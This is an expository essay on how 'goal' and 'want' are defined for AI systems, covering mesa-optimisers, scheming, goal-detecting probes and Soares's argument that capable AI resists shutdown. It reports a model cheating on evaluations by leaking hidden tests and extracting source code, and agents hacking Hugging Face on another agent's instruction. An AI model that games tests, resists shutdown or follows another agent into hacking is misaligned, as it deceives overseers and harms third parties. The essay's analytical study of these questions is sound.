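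In Rao and Georgeff's logic, every agent still has some unwanted goals, namely all logical truths and everything that follows logically from her other goals. They mention a weaker kind of logic that would partly solve this, but prefer to keep the standard one.

Their treatment of giving up is clearer than Cohen and Levesque's. They distinguish three kinds of commitment, which a cat can illustrate:

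- A **blindly committed** cat keeps its intention until it believes it has caught a mouse.
- A **single-minded** cat also gives up if it stops believing that it can catch one.
- An **open-minded** cat gives up if catching a mouse stops being one of its goals, for instance when it hears the tin.

Another of their axioms requires an agent to drop each intention eventually, which rules out putting things off for ever. Together, the two axioms imply that a blindly committed cat will one day believe it has caught a mouse. If there are no mice, that belief will be false. So besides settling how words are used, the axioms imply a claim about the cat's future beliefs that could turn out to be wrong. Rao and Georgeff described such results as "not as useful as one would like", partly because they hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

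### When two aims share the same futures

*Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) uses another dental patient to show a further limit of any definition based only on which futures contain an outcome. The patient is certain to lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the risk to 50%. He agrees to it, intending to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth but not intending to have a 50% chance of losing them. The two descriptions are true in exactly the same futures, so such a definition cannot count one as his goal without also counting the other.

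Ignorance can't explain the difference either, because the patient knows that the descriptions go together. Khaitovich and Özgün explain it by control. The patient can lower the risk, but he can do nothing about the risk that remains. Similarly, a woman who intends to pay her taxes to stay out of trouble may know that the king always spends the money on ceremonies, without intending to fund them.

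Khaitovich and Özgün discuss an earlier proposal by Beddor and Goldstein, which ties each intention to a decision problem, a division of the possible futures into the options the agent is considering. Someone deciding whether to reach the station by bus, by tram or on foot can intend to take "a bus or a tram", because that combines two of the options. The first patient is deciding whether to have a filling. A filling could conceivably be painless, so pain is neither one of her options nor a combination of them, and she doesn't intend it. But the options are sets of futures, so the proposal can't distinguish the two descriptions of a 50% chance. Khaitovich and Özgün therefore make the decision problem depend on what a proposition is about as well as on which futures it is true in.

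Programmers have also stipulated weaker goal operators. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, an agent's goals need not include everything they imply, and two of its goals may contradict each other. A person could then have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the office without having the impossible goal of being in both places. The operator still treats logically equivalent statements as the same goal, a rule that Khaitovich and Özgün reject for intentions.

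In ordinary usage, what someone is aiming at can depend on how she thinks of it. Her internal representation of the goal might capture this, but a set of futures doesn't.

### An objective inside the system

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a definition that requires such a representation. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or other options for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. They had neural networks in mind. Training searches for a network that does well on some task, and the resulting network might also search, with an objective of its own.

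They distinguish this internal objective from the behavioural objective, which the system appears to pursue. Suppose a robot mouse scores each neighbouring square by how close it is to the cheese, then moves to the best one, or stays put if it is already on the best. On an open floor it always reaches the cheese, so an observer would say that its goal is to get cheese. If somebody then builds a wall between them, the mouse walks up to the wall and stops, because every way round begins with a step away from the cheese. Its internal objective was only to be close to the cheese, and a researcher who had found that objective in the program could have predicted the failure.

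A system can also have a behavioural objective without an internal one, like Shah's program that plays noughts and crosses from a table. A robot mouse on a 5-by-5 grid could reach the cheese using a table of 600 entries, one for each way of placing the mouse and the cheese in different squares. The mouse would score as high as any mouse can on MacDermott and colleagues' behavioural measure. It isn't an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it neither searches nor represents an objective.

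A second robot, an optimiser, could behave identically by predicting where each series of moves would lead, giving a score of 1 to any series that reaches the cheese, and choosing the shortest of those. An engineer could make it fetch water instead by giving the score of 1 to any series that reaches water, without changing anything else.

The thermostat doesn't meet the definition for a different reason. It has a target, shown on its dial, but doesn't search for ways to reach it.

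A definition that requires an internal objective can describe a system that behaves well while pursuing something else, which behavioural definitions have trouble describing. But the word "explicitly" is hard to apply to trained networks. In a program that a person wrote, someone can point to the line that gives cheese a score of 1, whereas a trained network consists of unlabelled numbers. The definition gives no test for whether a pattern in those numbers is an explicit objective or merely has similar effects. Until someone supplies a test, the definition can't settle which hard cases count as optimisers.

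### Clean and messy goal-directedness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between clean and messy goal-directedness in *Scheming AIs* (2023). In a system with clean goal-directedness, the goal is separate from the system's beliefs and its general ability to get things done, so one could in principle replace the goal and keep the rest. A system with messy goal-directedness pursues its goal through a tangle of overlapping heuristics, and no single component contains the goal.

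The second robot mouse is clean. The one with the table is a poor example of a messy system, because a single unexpected wall would make it fail. A better example is a mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese, follows any wall it bumps into, backs out of dead ends and avoids places it has just visited. Together, these habits might get it to the cheese in most mazes, including new ones, although none of them represents the goal of getting cheese. People may be more like this mouse than like the clean robot. They pursue goals, but nobody has found a part of the brain that could be swapped to change someone's goal from becoming a violinist to becoming a dentist.

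Carlsmith allows for messy goal-directedness, in which a system pursues goals without having a separable goal component. That seems right, but it creates a problem for anybody who wants to define goals by internal structure. A researcher who looks for a goal component and finds none can't conclude that the system has no goals. To say that a tangle of heuristics amounts to one goal and not another, she has to consider what the heuristics achieve together, which means going back to behaviour.

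### Classifiers that look for goals

Researchers have nevertheless tried to detect goals from the inside. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, began with a definition that compares two ways of generating a policy. One way is to pick a policy completely at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that earns nearly as much of that reward as possible. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it. If the two methods are equally common to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

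*G* = *P* / (1 − *P*),

where *P* is the probability that the policy came from the second method. A policy with *P* = 0.8 therefore has a score of 4. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to estimate *P*.

They first tried this in 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. They worked out the best policy in half of them and used random policies in the other half. The most useful clue for telling the two kinds of policy apart was how often a policy stayed where it was, which random policies did more. The next most useful was how many other states it could reach. Both are signs of keeping one's options open, which earlier research had linked to seeking power. On the first clue, a cat that stays put everywhere would look more like a random policy than a cat that stays put only at a mousehole.

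For language models they used a stricter comparison, between policies for sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, and policies for rewards spread over many states. They reasoned that an agent has to look further ahead when rewards are rare. They trained copies of Meta's early open model LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on only one token per sequence. A classifier then learned to tell the copies apart by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies that had received feedback on ten tokens between the other two groups.

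This shows that a classifier can recognise traces of the kind of training a model received, but it is much weaker evidence about goals. A language model that gets feedback on one random token doesn't have to plan any further ahead than one that gets feedback on all of them, and Xu and Rivera said that their set-up was only analogous to sparse rewards. Even a high score doesn't identify what goal, if any, the model is pursuing.

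In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach. Two systems, or one system at different times, can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, so there may be no common pattern for a classifier to learn. They also doubt that a goal is always entirely inside the agent. For example, a mouse might learn to look for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus even if she doesn't know it.

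Rajcic and Søgaard tested the first objection by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then used other classifiers to predict which task each network had learned, based on its weights, the numbers fixed by training. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks don't encode their goals directly.

A classifier may fail because it reads the weights in the wrong way, even if they contain the information it needs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do −2 and −3, while 2 and −3 multiply it by −6. What the network does depends on the product of the weights, which can't be worked out from either weight alone or from their sum. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limits of their classifiers could explain the result. Their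 networks also had nothing like a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since they only sorted points into groups. Xu and Rivera's classifiers for language models read activations, which may be easier to interpret than weights. The experiment is a good reason not to expect every classifier to find a goal, but it doesn't show that there are no goals to find.

The yellow cheese example is a better objection to some definitions than to others. If a goal is whatever outcome the mouse's behaviour tends towards, the goal is cheese, and looking inside the mouse won't reveal it. If a goal is an objective that the mouse represents, the goal is something yellow, and offering the mouse a lemon would show the difference.

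### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues made a more detailed attempt in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026). They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through square grids towards a marked goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each.

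The model made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring one direction or corner.

Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch the key first, it succeeded in 100% of runs. When there was no door and the key was useless, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but still collected the key in 17%. Three quarters of its unnecessary moves took it towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and one passed over a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of these runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys help players progress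 in games.

They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that extract particular information from a network's activations. One probe, trained to reconstruct the map, identified about 70% of squares correctly before the model began to reason about its move. It tended to mark several squares around the true goal as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps away, even in the largest grids. On 11 by 11 grids, a simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations had an accuracy of 39%, compared with nearly 76% for the better one.

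Next, the researchers checked whether the model's moves made sense on the reconstructed map. On average 82.5% did, as did 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. They took this to mean that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise internal picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be so, but overall the real grid accounted for the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did. The map did better when the researchers considered several likely positions for the model and the goal, but this is an easier test because a move has more chances of being right.

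Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contained some information about later moves, but the probe couldn't reliably recover a plan from them. After reasoning, the map and the longer plans became harder to recover, and the activations seemed to represent mainly the next step.

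### What would make it a goal

A successful probe shows that someone can work out the goal square's location from the model's activations. The prompt had already given the model that location, so we would expect the activations to contain some trace of it. A model can also represent the location without pursuing it, just as a person watching a mouse in a maze can know where the cheese is without trying to get it.

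The evidence would be stronger if changing the representation changed what the model did. Arghal and colleagues tested this in preliminary experiments. They moved the model or the goal in a grid, took the resulting activations, and inserted them into a run on the original grid. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The first replacement is much like showing the model another grid, and the second is close to replacing the answer. Arghal and colleagues said a causal link between the representations and the behaviour remains to be shown.

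Even if the experiment had worked in a single layer, it would have changed the model's belief about where the goal was, not the goal itself. Similarly, telling a cat's owner that the cat food has moved to another shelf changes where he looks, but he still wants cat food.

To find a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, one could use a grid that contains both a goal square and a key. In some runs the prompt would tell the model to reach the key, and in others to reach the goal square. The researchers would look for a small set of activations that they could copy from the first kind of run to the second, and would then check that:

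1. the model heads for the key, although the prompt names the goal square;
2. its map of the grid, as far as a probe can tell, stays the same;
3. it finds its way to the key around walls in grids that the researchers didn't use to choose the activations; and
4. it compares possible routes or moves by how well they lead to the key.

The first three results would be good evidence of a separable goal, because they would show that changing one part redirects the model's abilities without changing its beliefs. The fourth would show that the model searches, as the definition requires. If no small set of activations could redirect the model's abilities in this way, the model might still be goal-directed in Carlsmith's messy sense.

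GOAL would require different evidence, because it depends only on what the model's chosen futures contain. In these grids, the model picks up a key automatically by stepping on its square. If every route the model would take crosses that square, simply because it lies in the only corridor, then collecting the useless key is a goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense, just as pain was for the patient who wanted a filling.

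## When an argument slips from the technical sense to the ordinary one

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, their dental patient has pain as a goal because she expects the filling she has chosen to hurt. Suppose someone adds that people are usually disappointed when they miss a goal, and concludes that she will be disappointed if the filling is painless. The conclusion is absurd, even though the first premise is true in the technical sense of "goal" and the second is true in the everyday sense.

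Mistakes like this have a common form:

1. This system has a goal. (True in the stipulated sense.)
2. Anything that has a goal behaves in a certain way. (True in the ordinary sense.)
3. So this system behaves in that way.

If "goal" has its stipulated sense throughout, line 2 is unsupported, and if it has its ordinary sense throughout, line 1 is. To repair the argument, one has to show that systems with a goal in the stipulated sense behave in that way. The definition can't show this, because a conservative definition proves nothing new about behaviour. Sen made a similar complaint about Harsanyi, who proved a theorem about utility and drew a conclusion about well-being.

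Nobody would fall for the argument about the patient, but the same slip is harder to notice when the conclusion is plausible.

### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Some people noticed that large language models didn't seem to want very much, and asked when those who had predicted AI "agents" would change their minds. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long-horizon tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

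Soares stipulated that an AI system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence. The definition doesn't involve feelings or any other inner state. Borrowing an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares said we wouldn't ordinarily say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

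Soares thought that a system that succeeds at long tasks would have this kind of wanting, because nobody can plan for every surprise in advance. Suppose a biologist will run twenty experiments in a row, each with three possible results. A complete plan would need a branch for each of the 3²⁰ possible sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion, and she would follow only one of them. It is far easier to choose each step after seeing the latest result. But a system that works this way has to keep returning to the same target, or each surprise will divert it.

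He added that the target need not be the one the system was trained on. Early humans behaved as though they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, but birth control later showed that they had wanted other things, such as good meals and admiring friends, which used to go along with having descendants. He ended by warning that a machine that is very good at getting past obstacles will see people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

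Soares called his own post vague and didn't number his claims, but they amount to something like this:

1. An AI system that succeeds at long, difficult tasks brings about some outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles.
2. A system that does this wants the outcome. (This is the definition.)
3. The outcome it wants is probably not quite the one its developers intended.
4. A system that wants an outcome will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle, and try to get round it.
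5. So an AI system that succeeds at long, difficult tasks will try to get round attempts to shut it down, probably for the sake of something nobody intended.

Premise 2 is a stipulation, so a reader can replace "wants an outcome" in premise 4 with its definition. Premise 4 then becomes the claim that a system which brings about an outcome despite many obstacles will also try to get around an attempt to shut it down. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition, because the "many obstacles" need not include shutdown attempts.

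The gap is easy to miss because "obstacle" is ambiguous too. A shutdown is an obstacle because it would prevent the outcome, but the obstacles in premise 1 are those a system actually overcomes in its work, such as a failed experiment or a missing part. In his own sentence about shutdown, Soares mentions obstacles but doesn't use the word "want".

One commenter illustrated this with chess. Soares had granted that a chess program wants, to some degree, to win, since it steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. But if the opponent tips over the board, the program does nothing. The commenter concluded that either the program wants to win, and we can infer little about what a system does in the real world from what it wants, or it doesn't, and a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything.

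Soares fairly answers that the program copes with only one narrow kind of obstacle. A system that has dealt with broken tools, missing information and uncooperative people seems more likely to deal with a new kind of obstacle than one that has dealt only with chess moves. This is a reasonable argument for premise 4, but it is a prediction about machines, and its strength doesn't depend on the word "want".

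### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who had proposed the approval-directed agent, objected in the comments. Suppose a language model is good at answering the question "Which action would get the most X?" and adjusts its advice whenever something goes wrong. If someone connects it to equipment that carries out the advice, the combined system wants X by Soares's definition. But the same model will help anyone who would rather have Y and asks about that instead.

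Christiano pointed out that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI system wants. Someone might define "want" so that any system that achieves a long task wanted to achieve it, then claim that a system that wants something will undermine its overseers' tests and safety measures. He thought that an argument combining the two got most of its force from "equivocating between definitions of want".

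His second complaint was that if a model counts as wanting whatever it is prompted to pursue, then the models of 2023 already wanted things, and it was hard to see what Soares meant by saying that they didn't seem to. The people Soares was answering knew that one could prompt a model to pursue an outcome. They meant that models didn't have stable preferences of their own, or preferences about their training.

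Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also taken part in the earlier debate over how to define goal-directedness, agreed in his reply that the risk arguments depend on people failing to notice or control what an AI system wants. But he said the definition of "want" should not include this failure, since a system that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe and would still want something. He proposed first establishing that success at long tasks goes with wanting, then arguing separately about whether people will be able to see and control what such systems want. He said the models of 2023 did want things when suitably prompted, though much less than a human does.

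Kokotajlo is right about the definition. If "wanting" included resistance to control, premise 4 would be trivial, but premise 1 would no longer lead to it, since a system can finish a long task without resisting anybody. Shah had left power-seeking out of "goal-directed" for much the same reason. But Kokotajlo's reply concedes most of what Christiano was arguing for, because if control is a separate question, Soares's post hasn't answered it.

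There is also some doubt about which system has the want. If the system includes the prompt, it pursues X, and replacing the prompt makes it a different system. Without the prompt, the model pursues nothing in particular. Another commenter similarly said that the inputs and outputs of the model alone might show no worrying wants, while those of the model combined with the program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step might show some. Anyone asking whether a system will resist new instructions has to specify whether those instructions come from inside or outside the system.

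The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt described how a system could succeed at a long task without wanting the result. Suppose people train an AI system to work on six-month projects, and a human reviews each hour's actions and rates how good they look for the project. The system might learn to do what the reviewer will rate highly without caring how the project turns out. Greenblatt admitted that such a system could be much less effective than one trained on final results, but thought nobody had shown that it must be.

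Greenblatt also thought that the language-model agents of 2023 posed little risk from hidden wants, because people had written the prompts and programs that kept them on task. He warned that this might change if their ability came mostly from reinforcement learning. His warning is relevant now, because Levine describes reinforcement learning as the dominant technique for training AI agents. Kokotajlo had been optimistic only about systems whose reasoning people could read and trust, and Levine says that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing their reasoning down.

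### What would support the missing premise

Premise 4 needs evidence from cases where an overseer tries to stop or redirect a system that already copes well with other difficulties. Suppose researchers ask a model to move a company's records to a new database. On some runs, a server fails halfway through. On others, the person in charge tells the model to stop or gives it a different job.

Suppose one model finishes 40 of 100 tasks when the server fails, and carries on after 2 of 100 orders to stop. A later model finishes 80 tasks and also carries on after 2 orders. This would count against premise 4, because the later model gets past twice as many ordinary obstacles but is no more likely to treat an order to stop as an obstacle. If it carried on after 20 orders, that would count in favour of the premise. Some of the orders should come when the model has good reason to think nobody will notice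 if it ignores them, because a model that hides its resistance would pass the other tests.

Measuring ability cannot replace these tests. METR (2026), an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, said in its summary of an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that it did not attempt to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

In another evaluation, which comes closer to the question of control, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task disallows, as cheating. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

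Under Soares's definition, a model that gets past a test's safeguards to score well looks more like it wants a high score than like it wants to do the task. This fits his claim that a system may pursue a target other than the intended one. It also fits Christiano's view, in the same thread, that a system which earns high reward in many situations is likely to want the reward or something that regularly goes with it. Levine is more cautious and notes that systems trained to maximise a reward often don't seek it once they are in use.

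GPT-5.6 Sol did not resist being shut down in these examples, though, so they support premise 3 better than premise 4. METR also believes that the prompts in an evaluation can affect how often a model cheats. Christiano's point about control would still hold if rewording the prompts stopped most of the cheating, but it would be doubtful if the model kept cheating under every wording that forbade it.

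Premise 4 could also fail for a system that clearly wants something. In a later review of Soares's post, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed that being good at long tasks and trying hard to accomplish long-term goals are two descriptions of one thing. But he thought an AI system could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and that the second want might outweigh the first when they conflicted, as it can in people. The system might also want things in a way that never made deceiving its overseers attractive, even in unfamiliar situations. Or people could decide not to build systems that pursue long projects without a human in the loop, though Byrnes acknowledged the economic pressure to build them.

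### The prediction since 2023

Soares was describing 2023 when he said that AI wasn't very good at long tasks. METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced a way to track the change. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

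Soares predicted that as AI got better at long tasks, it would also behave more as though it wanted things. The evidence supports this, at least for software. The 2025 paper attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and an improved ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports preliminary results from simple tests of skills such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems.

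So models that are good at long tasks do seem to be good at recovering when something goes wrong. This supports premise 1, but only a little, because the connection was very likely to hold anyway. Soares had called it almost tautological, and it would have been more surprising to find a model that finished long tasks but never recovered from a mistake.

The tasks are also tidier than the ones Soares had in mind. METR's are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that the benchmark greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that models can do. If he is right, models handle the large and surprising world in Soares's argument less well than the 16-hour figure suggests.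 That figure also measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long a model worked alone, and models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

People in the 2023 thread tried to agree on a test in advance. One commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a novel picked at random from an American bookshop. The commenter expected it to do so without any general tendency to pursue goals across situations. Kokotajlo answered that people disagreed about whether such a system would still be as much of a tool as GPT-4 was, and that nobody had said how to measure that. The test on novels could have left that disagreement unresolved.

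Longer horizons don't change the meaning of "want". A model that completes a day's work despite several setbacks wants to complete it in Soares's sense. Whether it would defend the task against its users and whether it would mind failing are separate questions, which measuring horizons doesn't answer.

### Earlier warnings

The philosopher Charles Stevenson described a related problem in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938). A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but leaves its emotional force largely unchanged, and so changes what people approve or disapprove of. In Stevenson's example, people who admire the cultured are told that true culture is imaginative sensitivity rather than wide reading. They may then come to admire imaginative sensitivity without hearing any reason to.

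A manufacturer could do this by defining a "caring" thermostat as one that keeps a room within half a degree of its setting. The thermostat might well meet the definition, but the manufacturer would be hoping buyers felt about it as they do about people who care for them. Stevenson's diagnosis doesn't fit Soares very well, because Soares named his special sense in the title, repeated that he was making no claim about feelings, and gave a reason for his alarm that doesn't depend on the word.

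Computer scientists have an additional temptation to make this slip, because they name the parts of their programs. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised what he called wishful mnemonics, names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that describe what a programmer hopes the code does. He advised programmers to use a name like G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the code did what they had hoped.

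The robot mouse from the discussion of internal objectives illustrates the test. Suppose its program stores the cheese's position under the name GOAL. Renaming the variable G0034 doesn't change how the mouse moves, so the name isn't evidence that the variable is a goal. But if an engineer replaces the cheese's position with the water's and the mouse goes to the water, she has good reason to call G0034 the mouse's goal.

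Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt renewed the complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), warning against suggestive definitions, in which researchers name a new technical term with an everyday word and so bring in its associations without arguing for them. These associations can reassure people as well as alarm them. Everitt and colleagues' score for "goal-directedness" measures how fully a model uses its abilities on the task in its prompt. A company could truthfully report that its model had a low score, and readers might conclude that the model had no goals of its own to worry about. But a model that neglected its task because it was pursuing something else would also get a low score.

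### "Adopted the goal"

McDermott's test is useful for a sentence that Levine wrote in September 2026. In July of that year, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Levine writes that hundreds of them "adopted the goal of hacking the site" and adds that another AI agent, not a human, had supplied this goal. Suppose the sentence said instead that hundreds of agents had adopted the G0034 of hacking the site. To turn it back into a claim about the agents, one has to choose a definition:

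| Meaning of "goal" | What the sentence then claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome that a system brings about despite obstacles | The agents began to head for a break-in and found other routes when something blocked them | Records of what they did after failed attempts |
| A hypothesis that predicts behaviour | Supposing that they were trying to break in predicts what they did next | Predictions checked against their later actions |
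| A chosen future | They settled on a course of events that included the break-in | Their plans, so far as their written reasoning is a reliable guide |
| An outcome pursued for its own sake | They would have broken in even if it had got them nothing else | Tests in which breaking in leads nowhere |
| An objective inside the system | Each agent represented the break-in and searched for options that scored well on it | Experiments on the model's activations |

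Levine's paragraph suggests that he needs the predictive sense of "goal". Just before the sentence, he says that Dennett's intentional stance is an increasingly useful way to describe and predict what AI agents do, and notes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. His sentence is modest and quite likely true if it is read as a claim about prediction.

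It would be much harder to show that the agents pursued the break-in for its own sake. They may have broken in only to do what the other agent had asked, in which case the break-in was a means, like the square that Kenton and colleagues' mouse stands on to reach its cheese. Investigators had transcripts of the agents reasoning about how to carry out the hack, but those can't show that the network contains a separate objective.

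Levine mentions where the goal came from because he is answering people who say that software has no goals and that the goal belongs solely to its human operator. The incident is a good reply to the claim that an operator always supplies the goal, but a weaker one to the claim that software can't have a goal. If a cat knocks a thermostat's dial to 25, no person has chosen that temperature, but few people would say the thermostat now wants a warmer room in the way its owner might.

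"Adopted" may also suggest that the agents had made the goal their own and would have kept it. Levine doesn't claim this, and his sentence gives no evidence for it. Agents that took up a goal because of one message might have dropped it because of another, in which case Christiano's point about prompts would apply to them. But Christiano was imagining a person writing the new prompt, whereas Levine says an AI agent supplied this goal.

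## Whether to keep the word, mark it or replace it

A theorist who gives "goal" a technical sense can keep the word and state its new meaning, mark it with a prefix or subscript, or use a different word. Levine could have marked it by writing that the agents adopted the "quasi-goal" of hacking the site, or replaced it by writing that they began to steer towards a break-in.

The case for keeping "goal" is that people already know how to make predictions with it. If an engineer says that a robot's goal is its charging point, a visitor can predict that it will go round a chair and try another door if the first is shut. The visitor couldn't predict this if told only that the charging point is the robot's G0034. Drew McDermott recommended such names, but even he granted that in ordinary programming it is "liberating and enlightening" to refer to parts of a program by their purposes (quoted in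 TurnTrout's *Danger of Suggestive Terminology*).

But the visitor may also expect the robot to be annoyed if somebody moves the charger. Keeping the word works only if people know which predictions to drop. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) notes that people say a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that a mail server won't talk to the network. Shanahan considers this harmless because nobody then tells the mail server to try harder. With language models, it is less obvious which predictions to drop. Shanahan notes that telling a model to "think step by step" can improve its reasoning, and encouragement helped one of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested. Someone who has seen encouragement work has less reason to be sure that the model won't also resent an interruption.

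A new word brings fewer of these expectations. Shanahan praises researchers who wrote that a language model stores "factual associations", where others might have said "knowledge". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, suggests saying that AI systems "predict" and "steer", words he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rather than that they believe and desire. "Steer" still suggests an agent in control, but it doesn't suggest that the agent can be disappointed. But readers have to learn a new word before they can use it to make predictions. If they mentally translate it as "goal" every time, the old expectations will return, and the text won't show that they have.

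### Quasi-desires

The philosopher David Chalmers marks the word. His paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* begins with hundreds of emails he has received from people who think a new AI entity, which he calls "Aura", has emerged from their conversations with a language model. They often say that Aura has beliefs and projects of its own.

One theory, interpretivism, would make it fairly easy to agree with them. It holds that a system has a desire if one can interpret its behaviour in the right way as that of something with the desire, which is close to Dennett's view of the intentional stance. But in a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers says that most philosophers don't think this is enough. He therefore takes the interpretivist's definition and attaches it to a new term:

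*x* quasi-desires *p* =df one can interpret *x*'s behaviour, by an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that desires *p*.

Chalmers defines "quasi-belief" in the same way and calls the result quasi-interpretivism. An interpretivist would offer the defining condition as a theory of desire, whereas Chalmers only stipulates it. If a system could behave exactly as if it desired something while desiring nothing, interpretivism would be false, but Chalmers's definition would be unaffected.

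*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) discusses a model that invents a name for part of a diagram. The paper argues that saying the model intends the name to refer to that part explains its answers more simply than describing the details of its implementation. The same evidence would support attributing a quasi-intention to the model, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

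The weak point in Chalmers's definition is the word "appropriate". Armstrong and Mindermann showed that opposite desires can fit the same behaviour. So without a rule for choosing between interpretations, a mouse that runs to its cheese quasi-desires both to get the cheese and to avoid it. People will agree on an interpretation without a rule in easy cases, such as a program that plays an Atari game and keeps raising its score. In harder cases the theorist still needs something like the measures of prediction that MacDermott and colleagues or Orseau and colleagues proposed.

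Chalmers himself calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires "cheap". A Roomba robot vacuum cleaner has them if it carries a map, since one can interpret it as believing that a flat has a certain shape and desiring to cover the floor. Congdon objects that a term that applies so easily leaves us little better off. By this definition, the basic 1960s chatbot ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about whoever was typing, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model doesn't feel to him like one of degree. He is right that we learn very little from being told that a system has quasi-desires, just as we learn very little from being told that it maximises some utility function. The useful claims are about which quasi-desires a system has and how robust they are.

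Congdon doubts that a model's quasi-beliefs hold up well, because they "invert instantly" if he tells it to act as a villain. Chalmers answers worries of this kind by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour, even if a system is too erratic to interpret in some areas. The villain example is also weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks, because the model's behaviour before and after the instruction may fit a single quasi-desire to do what the user asks. A model that dropped its task after an irrelevant remark would be better evidence.

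The paper also takes a position on what has the quasi-desires, a question that Christiano's prompted model left open. Chalmers attributes them to a "thread", the series of processing steps that pass on the history of one conversation, rather than to the trained model or the hardware. A thread in which somebody asks how to get the most X and a thread in which somebody asks about Y are therefore different quasi-agents, even though both use the same trained model.

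### Quasi-goals

In March 2026 a contributor to an online forum adopted Chalmers's prefix and extended it to "quasi-goal" and "quasi-value". The contributor complained that discussions of what models believe or pursue often turn into arguments about whether they can really believe or pursue anything. For example, a programmer might wonder whether a model believes it is writing code for Linux or Windows, since this could affect which library functions it calls. If someone objects that language models have no beliefs, the programmer can avoid the argument by asking whether the model quasi-believes it is writing for Linux.

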